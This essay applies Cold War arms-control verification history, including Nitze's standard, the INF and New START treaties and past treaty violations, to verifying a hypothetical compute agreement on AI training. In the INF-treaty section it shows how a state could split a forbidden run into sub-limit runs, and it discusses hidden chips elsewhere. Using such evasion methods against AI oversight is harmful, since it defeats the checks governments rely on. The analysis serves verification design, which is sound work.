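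The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes this as a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection. The administration had decided that SALT II, signed in 1979, did not meet it. But both administrations promised to detect dangerous violations in time to respond, and they disagreed mainly about whether satellites and other remote surveillance could do this without inspectors on the ground.

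The best-known definition comes from Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control. In 1988 he explained the standard to senators considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, a 2010 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quotes him in full. Under his standard, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

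Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 for START, a treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. According to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005), Baker also wanted verification to reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. This made the standard stricter, because verification also had to detect violations that were not dangerous by themselves.

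Officials used both parts of the standard again in 2010 for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said in *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty* (2010) that the United States could detect significant cheating well before it became a threat. It could also detect lesser activities that might lead to a threat if nobody noticed them, she said. The Senate made its approval conditional on a presidential certification, and in February 2011 President Obama certified that the United States could ensure effective monitoring and "timely warning" (White House, *Message from the President on the New START Treaty*, 2011).

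### The four conditions

Under Nitze's definition, verification is effective only if the verifier can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. According to the U.S. Senate report, when the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. Even early detection would not have enabled the United States to deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the violation.

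Nitze explained in a December 1987 address how the conditions worked together. A copy is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets could hide an INF missile on their territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of preventing this, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection. Nitze concluded that they could not keep a militarily significant secret force. He later told senators that such a force would become steadily less reliable, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony.

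The INF Treaty therefore met the standard even though inspectors might never find a particular missile. They needed to notice the activities that would make a collection of missiles useful.

The U.S. Senate report criticises the definition for leaving out deterrence, since the best verification discourages cheating. The wording does omit deterrence, but Nitze said in his 1987 address that the ability to detect and respond would deter violations. In 2010, Gottemoeller made deterrence an explicit part of the judgement. She considered deterrence strongest when significant violations were likely to be detected and a cheater had little to gain and potentially much to lose.

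### What counted as militarily significant

Analysts judged whether a violation mattered by comparing the forces a cheater could add with the forces that would survive an attack. Hafemeister, who worked on START for the Foreign Relations Committee, says the committee's 1992 report used an exchange model, which calculates how many weapons each side would have left after a nuclear attack, first with both sides complying and then with one side cheating. If the results are similar, the violation has little military value.

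A rough calculation for New START shows how this works. The United States planned to keep up to 420 single-warhead missiles in silos and 240 missiles on submarines. Suppose submarines carrying 160 of those 240 missiles are at sea, each missile has four warheads, and Russia can't find the submarines. Then 640 warheads survive whatever Russia does. Suppose also that Russia fires two warheads at each silo, each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo, and Russia saves its other declared warheads for other targets. About 4% of the silo missiles, or 17, survive, which brings the total to 657 warheads.

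If Russia has 100 hidden warheads, it can fire a third warhead at each of 100 silos. This destroys about three more missiles, and 654 warheads survive. The right-hand column of the table shows a country with only 100 single-warhead missiles, all in silos, and an opponent with 100 declared warheads.

| Hidden extra warheads | Survivors with submarines and 420 silos | Survivors with 100 silos only |
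|---|---|---|
| 0 | 657 | 20 |
| 50 | 655 | 12 |
| 100 | 654 | 4 |

The same 100 warheads make almost no difference to the large force but destroy four-fifths of what the small one would otherwise have left. Large arsenals therefore made small violations tolerable, especially when part of the arsenal was at sea. Halsted, a former official of the US arms control agency, made this argument for the INF Treaty in 1988 in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. Halsted thought cheating would be pointless when each side had more than 10,000 strategic weapons that the treaty didn't affect. The Soviets could also legally build long-range missiles to hit the same targets.

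Officials reached a similar conclusion about New START. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate in 2010 that he and the military leadership believed Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout". In the letter, which the U.S. Senate report quotes, he based this judgment on the verification measures and on the survivability and flexibility of American forces. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia added. The United States could also put more warheads on its own missiles and bombers, which it planned to deploy below capacity.

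Manzo (2010), in *A Contentious New START*, calls the surviving forces a passive hedge and the spare capacity an active one. The passive hedge works even if nobody detects the violation, while the active hedge works only if the United States learns of the cheating and decides to respond. Much of the confidence in New START came from the passive hedge, so that confidence is weaker evidence of how well inspectors could detect cheating.

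Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted a State Department assessment that "even large-scale cheating" would not affect American submarines and bombers. Bond (2010), in *New START Treaty*, asked what the treaty was worth if no level of cheating was significant. Keith Payne, another critic whom Manzo quotes, objected that American administrations since the 1960s had wanted their nuclear forces not only to be able to retaliate after an attack but also to reassure allies and provide a range of options in a crisis. A Heritage Foundation critique argued that officials who define the country's needs narrowly enough will find almost nothing militarily significant.

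General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate that without a treaty the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces and might build too few or too many of its own. That is a good reason to want inspections, but it doesn't show that they would catch a country determined to cheat. The critics were right that the standard is easier to meet when violations matter less.

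### Confidence without a probability

None of the official statements quoted here includes a probability in the standard. Nitze's definition uses the word "sure", and the test in the Gates letter is whether the United States "would be able to detect" a violation. An official who thought the chance of detection was 70% and one who thought it was 99% could both have signed the letter.

Intelligence agencies did grade their ability to monitor each treaty provision, but they expressed the grade as a level of confidence. The United States ratified START despite doubts about monitoring. In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee expected "relatively low levels of monitoring confidence" about the range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles. Gates, then director of central intelligence, testified that his agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and mobile missiles in storage.

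This was possible because officials judged monitoring and verification separately. Gottemoeller warned senators not to confuse the State Department's assessment that New START was verifiable with the intelligence agencies' confidence in monitoring it. Monitoring supplies evidence about what the other side is doing. To judge verification, officials combine that evidence with legal interpretation and an assessment of military consequences. They can accept low confidence in a count if even a large error would not be dangerous.

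The separation is useful, but it can also lead to pressure on analysts to change their estimates. In February 1988, while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, the New York City Tribune reported, citing unnamed sources, that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet force of SS-20 missiles. The clipping is in the same CIA file as Nitze's address. The Soviets had declared 650 SS-20s, and Hafemeister reports that they eliminated 654. That confirms the declaration but can't show whether the Soviets left any missiles out of it.

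Sampling could have given officials at least some of the missing probabilities. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year, which Bond put at 2% to 3% of the force. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and added two undeclared warheads to 40 of them. Ten random inspections would have a 65% chance of including at least one of the 40, and thirty inspections over three years would have a 96% chance. Russia would have gained 80 warheads, and Manzo says an extra 50 to 100 would not let it escape a devastating response. If Russia had cheated on only four missiles, the chance of inspecting at least one of them over three years would be 26%.

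The U.S. Senate report makes the same argument without the arithmetic. It says that clean inspections give more confidence as the number of inspections and the size of the suspected violation increase, and that a few years of inspections might be enough. It also explains why the real chance of detection could be lower. Russia could legally put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so one missile with too many might be a clerical error, and inspectors would need several such findings before they could infer systematic cheating.

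### Small violations and the Krasnoyarsk radar

Heritage Foundation writers in the 1980s thought concern with military significance had made the United States too tolerant. Dewey lists assumptions that he believed had relaxed the standard during SALT: that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating, that cheating would be irrational because the treaties were so important, and that any secret advantage would be too small to matter. He considered all of them false, arguing that the Soviets had violated agreements, often with military benefits, and had faced almost no political or military consequences.

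The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* adds that Washington had not responded effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so the Soviets kept what they gained. On this view, even a militarily trivial violation matters, because it tests whether the other side will respond. If the other side doesn't, the violator has reason to try something larger. A government that waits for a significant violation before responding may also teach its rival to expect no response to that one either.

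Dewey's main examples were a new long-range missile and a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar placed this way can warn of an attack but is less useful for directing interceptors against incoming missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across some 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. According to Dewey, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there.

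Few people disputed that the radar broke the treaty, but opinions differed on how much it mattered. Dewey believed it could help direct a defence against American missiles. Hafemeister calls it a clear violation, but one with no military significance for shooting down missiles. According to the U.S. Senate report, the Soviets probably chose the site because building and running the radar in a permitted location would have cost more. If so, they broke the treaty to save money rather than to prepare for a larger breach.

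This is a good reply to the claim that every violation reveals a plan to gain military advantage, but a weaker one to the argument about resolve. A government that breaks a treaty to save money still learns how its rivals react, and a large, stationary violation can escape notice for over a year, as the radar did. James Baker's criterion for START is a reasonable compromise, because the verifier must notice patterns of small violations but doesn't have to respond to each one as if it were dangerous.

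In 1992 the Senate asked the president to compare the military significance of treaty violations with that of what the treaties had achieved. Hafemeister complains that the 1993 reply devoted four pages to violations of the INF Treaty and about a fifth of a page to the overall assessment. By his account, the six violations it listed were mostly sloppiness and disagreements about procedure, while the Soviets had eliminated 1,846 missiles. Hafemeister had a stake in the complaint because he had helped to design the requirement, but the imbalance he describes is large.

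### Three inspections or seven

Even when governments put numbers on verification, they sometimes chose those numbers for political reasons. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

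According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much it feared that the inspectors would spy, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that had made inspections necessary.

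Haggling over the inspection quota alone made little technical sense, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose seismologists can't explain 100 tremors a year, and five of them are secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections have a 14% chance of including at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. If better instruments reduce the unexplained tremors to 20, including all five tests, the chances rise to 60% and 92%, so three inspections with good instruments are better than seven with poor ones. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a test site when they visit it.

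Technical evidence can narrow such a dispute without settling it. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of exposure. Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared training run a verifier must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Some objections would reveal real weaknesses, while others would come from opponents who want a standard no agreement can meet.

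Governments can also disagree about whether a violation has happened. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 study of verification, describes judging non-compliance as subjective and inseparable from its political setting. According to Hafemeister, six American agencies split three to three in 1987 on whether Soviet tests had probably exceeded a treaty limit on their size. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site showed that American analysts had not allowed enough for its geology. An error in converting chip models into H100e could similarly lead to a false accusation.

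### A significant violation of a compute agreement

The exchange model had an obvious measure of safety in the number of weapons that would survive, but a compute agreement has no accepted equivalent. Which violations count as significant would depend on whether governments were more afraid of falling behind a rival or of the forbidden AI model itself.

If other states fear falling behind, it is natural to compare the hidden chips with the chips those states could switch to training. Suppose a rival also has 2,000,000 declared H100e, which it uses for permitted work. A state with 20,000 hidden chips completes a run of 10^26 FLOP on day 145. The rival discovers this on day 200 and takes 60 days to decide on a response. It can then use its whole stock to complete an equally large run in about a day and a half, finishing 117 days after the violator. It can also keep training a hundred times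 as fast as the hidden chips can, so the violator would not stay ahead for long unless it had already used its lead to do something irreversible.

The rival's chips serve the same purpose as the spare warhead capacity that the United States kept under New START. The agreement determines how large a reserve of chips the rival can keep.

| Agreement | Chips a rival could switch to training | Time to match a run of 10^26 FLOP |
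|---|---|---|
| Limits training but leaves all chips in place | 2,000,000 | 1.5 days |
| Removes 95% of chips | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Allows only chips that can't train | 0 | no means of matching it |

As in the debate over *AI 2040*, the same hidden stock matters more when other states have fewer chips. In the first row, 20,000 hidden chips equal 1% of the rival's reserve, and in the second they equal 20%. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* makes the same point about warheads, noting that START's verification measures were part of a treaty that allowed 6,000 warheads. A compute agreement that allows fewer chips would therefore need better verification, although a large reserve makes open breakout easy.

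A reserve of chips is an active hedge, so it helps only after a state detects a violation and decides to respond. The closest equivalent to a passive hedge might be the major powers' existing nuclear forces. These would still deter an attack by a state with a somewhat better AI, but they would offer little protection if the AI could locate submarines or disable the systems that control the weapons. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition overcome them, and nobody knows how many hidden chips a state would need to achieve one. States therefore have no passive hedge against hidden chips as dependable as the submarines at sea.

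If governments fear the model itself, for example because its developers might lose control of it, matching the violation would only produce a second dangerous model. Every run large enough to create such a model would then be significant. The verifier could tolerate small violations only if the legal limit were well below the dangerous level. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and models become dangerous at 10^26. A run of 10^25 FLOP would violate the agreement but use only a tenth of the computing needed for a dangerous model. This margin could partly substitute for a large arsenal, because some violations would be illegal but not yet dangerous.

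Better algorithms would use up the margin. If they improved threefold each year, a hundredfold margin would last a little over four years. It would last about two and a half years if they improved sixfold each year, and about eleven years if they improved 1.5-fold.

The other conditions are also harder to meet than they were for missiles. Nitze could rely on flight tests and military training to expose a secret missile force, but a state can test an AI model in the same building where it trained the model. Hidden missiles become less reliable without testing, whereas hidden chips can do more each year as published algorithms improve, at least until the chips wear out. Brown could accept a year of weaker monitoring because the Soviets needed several years to exploit it. In one year, a state with 20,000 hidden chips could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP and get halfway through a third.

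Denying the violator the benefit of a violation may be the hardest condition to meet, because copies of a finished model can survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it. Daley says a system that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but not a warning. In this respect, a compute violation could resemble the Soviet biological weapons programme more than it resembles a few extra warheads.

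Daley also considers a more modest agreement, to which the standard would be easier to apply. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but could still carry them out. The purpose would be to prevent surprise. If one state hid a run, the other could respond by training a larger model without defeating that purpose. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. Late detection also does the least harm under those conditions.

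Under any agreement, states would have to decide how to respond to small violations. Suppose inspectors found ten undeclared clusters of 50 chips each. Together, the clusters would need almost 16 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only 58 days to complete one of 10^24 FLOP, so one government could dismiss them as careless bookkeeping while another treated them as an emergency. In Daley's example, the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. For clusters like these, they would have to specify whether inspectors should add the chips together and what size of training run to judge the total against.

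## How past violations were found and answered

A government that detects a violation still has to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought that debates about inspection neglected this decision. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that a state will be deterred only if it fears that the consequences of a violation will outweigh its gains. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), he added that even a very high detection probability will not deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

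*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's reasons for expecting weak reactions to violations. The injured state may not want to endanger other policies that seem more important than a violation it can no longer undo. International condemnation fades quickly, and economic sanctions are hard to sustain. Iklé also distinguished two kinds of military response. A "restorative" response brings back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for instance by resuming nuclear tests after a rival has tested in secret. The cheat then gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than if it had never signed. But it costs the injured state more money and increases the risk of an arms race, so the cheat may doubt that it will happen.

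### Seven cases

The table lists seven actual or suspected violations. "First solid evidence" is the earliest that outsiders are publicly known to have had. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner, in which case detection was faster and the response slower than the dates imply.

| Case | Violation began | First solid evidence | Public accusation | First halt or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
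| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | April 1979 or October 1989 (disputed) | March 1980 | April 1992 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | about 1982 | June 1991 | July 1991 | 1991 |
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | May 1992 | second half of 1992 | February 1993 | October 1994 |
| Iran's Natanz plant | about 2000 (disputed) | August 2002 or earlier | August 2002 | October 2003 |
| Syria's reactor | about 2001 | early 2007 | April 2008 | September 2007 |
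| Russia's 9M729 missile | mid-2000s (disputed) | 2008 | July 2014 | December 2017 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | about 2006 (disputed) | about 2007 (uncertain) | September 2009 | June 2010 |

The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention when the treaty took effect in 1975. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States raised the outbreak publicly a year later, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. The treaty had no inspectors who could check that explanation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on mutual visits, but the visits gradually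 stopped, and Washington still doubts that Russia complies.

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, but it began enriching uranium secretly after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. According to Baker, part of the programme operated in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned the programme's extent only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the ceasefire let inspectors search almost anywhere. That June, inspectors following leads from a defector and overhead images photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. The IAEA found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement in July, and inspectors later destroyed the main facilities. After another defection in 1995, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also planned to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel.

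North Korea is the clearest success for inspectors. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples that inspectors took from the plant suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in October 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had caught the false declaration.

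In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Whether the construction itself was a violation is disputed, because the rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But Iran had also carried out undeclared work with uranium, and environmental samples helped inspectors contradict its account. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. It resumed enrichment in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

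Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, and a few days later the American, British and French leaders accused Iran of having hidden it. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years, but exactly when they discovered it is not public. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, while Western governments dated the work to 2006 or earlier. The Security Council added sanctions in June 2010. The 2015 nuclear deal stopped enrichment at Fordow, Iran resumed it in 2019, and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

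Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. The building was visible to satellites, but an outer shell disguised its purpose. By early 2007 Israel had obtained photographs of the inside. It bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started operating, and the United States published its evidence seven months later. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Baker notes that this finding led to little diplomacy, because Syria was by then in a civil war.

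### A violation assembled from two legal tests

Among past violations, Russia's 9M729 missile has the best public timeline, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It did not cover missiles for ships or aircraft, and it allowed states to test those from fixed launchers on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

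According to American intelligence, Russia probably began developing a missile that violated the INF Treaty in the mid-2000s. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, instead place the decision to cheat after 2007, when Russia failed to persuade other countries to accept the treaty's limits. The United States had concerns by 2008, began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. A year later the Trump administration announced economic measures against the companies involved, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout and claimed that the missile's range was less than 480 km.

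A developer could split up a forbidden training run in a similar way. It could do several runs, each below the legal limit and each starting from the weights the previous one produced. An inspector who judged each run separately would find nothing wrong.

### Which took longer

| Case | Time to detect | From detection to halt or penalty | Which took longer | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
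| Soviet biological weapons | 4 or 14½ years | 13 or 2½ years | disputed | an accident, then a defector |
| Iraq | 9 years | weeks to months | detecting | post-war inspections, a defector, overhead images |
| North Korea | a few months | about 2 years | acting | inspectors' samples, satellites |
| Natanz | about 2 years | 14 months | detecting, slightly | an exile group, then samples |
| Syria | about 6 years | about 6 months | detecting | spies, satellites |
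| 9M729 | up to 3 years | about 9 years | acting | national intelligence |
| Fordow | about 1 year | about 3 years | probably acting | national intelligence |

Neither phase was consistently longer. Which phase was longer in the Soviet case depends on whether the anthrax outbreak counts as solid evidence or only as grounds for suspicion. For Natanz, it depends on what counts as action, because the first UN sanctions came more than four years after the site was exposed. Governments acted quickly in Iraq and Syria, where one side was ready to use force or had just used it, but they usually needed years when they relied on negotiation and sanctions.

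North Korea was the only case in which routine inspections produced the first solid evidence. In at least four of the other cases, decisive evidence came from spies or people who knew about the secret work. Samples and satellite images mostly confirmed existing suspicions or helped inspectors choose where to look.

These delays would be far too long to stop a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 145 days on 20,000 hidden chips. Even after detection, every response took longer than that except in Iraq, where inspectors already had sweeping powers. Delay did less harm in the nuclear cases because the programmes were so slow. Syria's reactor, for example, was still unfinished after six years.

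### Iklé's argument against the record

North Korea fits Iklé's argument best, since it was caught within months and still built nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme for 12 years after the first public accusation. The United States could not credibly threaten to rebuild its own biological weapons in response, because it had given them up in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, did not want them back.

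Russia kept its missile too. The American withdrawal was a restorative response, since it left both countries free to build the weapons they could have built without the treaty. It may not have been much of a penalty, because Anderson and Nelson describe a Russian government increasingly unhappy with the treaty, and NATO announced that it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

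The mild reaction may have been reasonable. Defense Secretary James Mattis thought the violation would give Russia no "significant military advantage", although he warned that tolerating it could undermine other agreements. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US government had to decide whether to punish a violation that seemed to have little military value.

Iraq and Syria count against Iklé's pessimism, because both lost what they had built. Roberts wrote in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and he treated Iraq as a continuing failure. But after the United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, American investigators found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The pressure had worked much better than Washington realised, though Iraq's past deception and incomplete cooperation made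 its compliance very hard to prove.

In both countries, though, force ended the programme, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Iklé was writing about two nuclear superpowers, for which punitive attacks on each other were already too dangerous. The United States and China would face the same danger under an AI agreement. The injured state could impose sanctions or resume its own AI development, but bombing a data centre near Beijing or in Virginia would be much riskier than Israel's strike in Syria.

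A response that eventually fails can also be worth making. The 1994 deal stopped North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated it for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea. Iran's first suspension lasted just over two years. Such delays are valuable if other states use the time to improve their defences or find a better settlement. Iklé's contrast between winning and losing tends to obscure this value.

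Roberts adds two obstacles that Iklé did not foresee. The first is that countries have little reason to help enforce a treaty when a violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed limited interest in North Korea's programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. The second is distrust of American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged the credibility of later accusations. He also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join sanctions. In the 9M729 dispute, too, outsiders struggled to judge the American claim, because the United States didn't publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017, three years after accusing Russia. A government that learned of a covert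 AI project from a spy would face a similar choice between protecting the source and persuading its allies.

### Violations that nobody found

The seven cases are all violations that somebody discovered. Hafemeister describes one discovered almost by accident. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty. The United States had not known until then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. Together they had 72, while the Soviet Union had eliminated 239 declared SS-23s under American inspection, so nearly a quarter of the combined total had been missing from the accounts. The United States called this a probable violation, but the law was unclear because the three countries had never joined the treaty. American negotiators had not asked about such missiles, partly because they did not want to discuss similar ones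 in West Germany. Chips that a party rents or places abroad could leave a similar gap in a compute agreement.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain entirely unknown. States want nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on other countries knowing about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are fairly persuasive for finished arsenals, although two of the ten states known to have built nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, were slow to say so. They are less persuasive for programmes that states abandoned early. And a covert AI project might be most useful while it remained secret, for example for breaking into rivals' computers.

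States also have some idea of the odds of being caught when they decide whether and how to cheat. Baker found no case in which a state had attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. States that cheated built secret sites instead. The lack of known attempts at safeguarded facilities could mean that inspections deterred diversion, or only that cheating elsewhere was easier. It also makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate, because inspectors had no known attempts to catch or miss.

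The same difficulty affects the Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying it, and inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. One detection in one case is weak evidence, because a system that caught only half of all violations would have the same record half the time.

The international network that monitors for nuclear tests registered all six of North Korea's known tests. Six detections in six tests rule out a detection rate below about 61% at the 95% confidence level. But North Korea announced its tests and made little effort to hide them, so this result reveals little about whether the network would detect a smaller explosion that a state had tried to muffle.

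### From nuclear history to a detection rate for AI

These cases give only a tentative yearly detection rate. Excluding North Korea's false declaration, the other six violations stayed hidden for a total of about 25 years, if the Soviet discovery is dated from the earlier evidence and the 9M729 is counted as hidden for three years. Six discoveries in 25 years imply a 21% chance of discovery each year, or 9% within the 145 days that the example state needs. If the Soviet programme counts as hidden until 1989, the yearly chance is about 16%.

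Undiscovered programmes would change the result much more. If three others had each stayed secret for 25 years, the same six discoveries would be spread over 100 years, and the chance of discovery would fall to about 6% a year, or 2% within 145 days. The record does not show how many such programmes there were, if any. The calculation also averages over cases as different as a Soviet programme that no inspector could visit and an Iranian plant that several intelligence services were looking for.

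Published research offers no firmer figure. Baker compares nuclear verification with AI in detail but draws qualitative lessons and gives no detection rate for AI projects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a numerical model, but it estimates how AI could help states hide or detect nuclear programmes. In the model, an S-shaped curve relates the chance of detection to the balance between technologies that help a state build weapons and those that help others notice. The model assumes as a starting point that the chance is 50% when the two are equal, so it would be a mistake to use that figure as a historical detection rate for covert AI projects.

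The physical evidence also differs, because a data centre produces nothing like missile flight tests or uranium particles. But it still needs people who know what it is for, so the methods that relied on people in Iraq, Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union should transfer better than environmental sampling. A small AI project might, however, have fewer potential defectors than a nuclear programme with its mines, plants and laboratories.

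A verifier could ask how large a violation could exist today without anyone knowing, instead of how often past cheats were caught. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, tried to estimate very roughly the largest undeclared nuclear stockpile or production effort that might escape detection. *How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar estimate for chips. Of about 20.2 million H100e produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for and put a ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. This ceiling does not depend on past cheats having been typical, but it is very high, because a million H100e could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

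## Inspection games and the detection odds that deter

Past violations suggest that other states would have roughly a 9% chance of discovering the example state's covert project before it finished a 145-day training run. That chance could deter a state with little to gain from cheating and a great deal to lose if caught. An inspection game, in which the state chooses whether to violate and the verifier chooses how to inspect, makes this comparison of gains and losses exact.

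### The deterrence threshold

Suppose the state gains G if it violates the agreement unseen, loses L if the verifier catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the verifier catches violations with probability p, a violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The state does better by complying when this is negative. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the deterrence threshold:

p = G ÷ (G + L).

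The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss L to the gain G. It is 10% if L is nine times G and 90% if G is nine times L. The table's right-hand column gives the yearly chance of discovery that a verifier would need to reach the threshold within a 145-day training run.

| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold | Yearly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 2.5% |
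| 9 times the gain | 10% | 23% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 83% |
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | 99.7% |

At the historical 9%, the loss would have to be about ten times the gain. L covers all the state's losses if it is caught, including sanctions, seized chips and lost membership benefits. If G and L are both 1, the threshold is 50%. If the agreement also gives members access to shared AI services worth 1, and a state would lose that access if caught, L rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 33%.

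If the penalty is stopping the project, p must be the chance of discovering the project in time. With a 50% yearly chance of discovery and 60 days needed to confirm and respond, the verifier would have a 15% chance of stopping the 145-day run, so the loss would have to be 5.7 times the gain to deter it. If experiments and failures doubled the project's length, the chance would rise to 35%, and a loss of 1.9 times the gain would be enough.

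The state also acts on what it believes the odds of detection are. If it thinks a verifier has a 20% chance of catching a violation, a verifier whose real chance is 60% deters it no better than one whose real chance is 20%. The verifier could correct the mistake by demonstrating its methods, but the state would then know more about how to evade them.

### Costly inspections and an odd result

A real verifier chooses how often to inspect, and each inspection uses resources. Suppose an inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 1 and always reveals a violation in time to prevent any harm, while an undetected violation lowers that payoff by 20. Both sides choose at the same time.

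| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | verifier −1, state 0 | verifier −1, state −L |
| Verifier does not inspect | verifier 0, state 0 | verifier −20, state G |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the verifier always inspected, the state would always comply, and the verifier could then save money by not inspecting. But if the verifier never inspected, the state would violate. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

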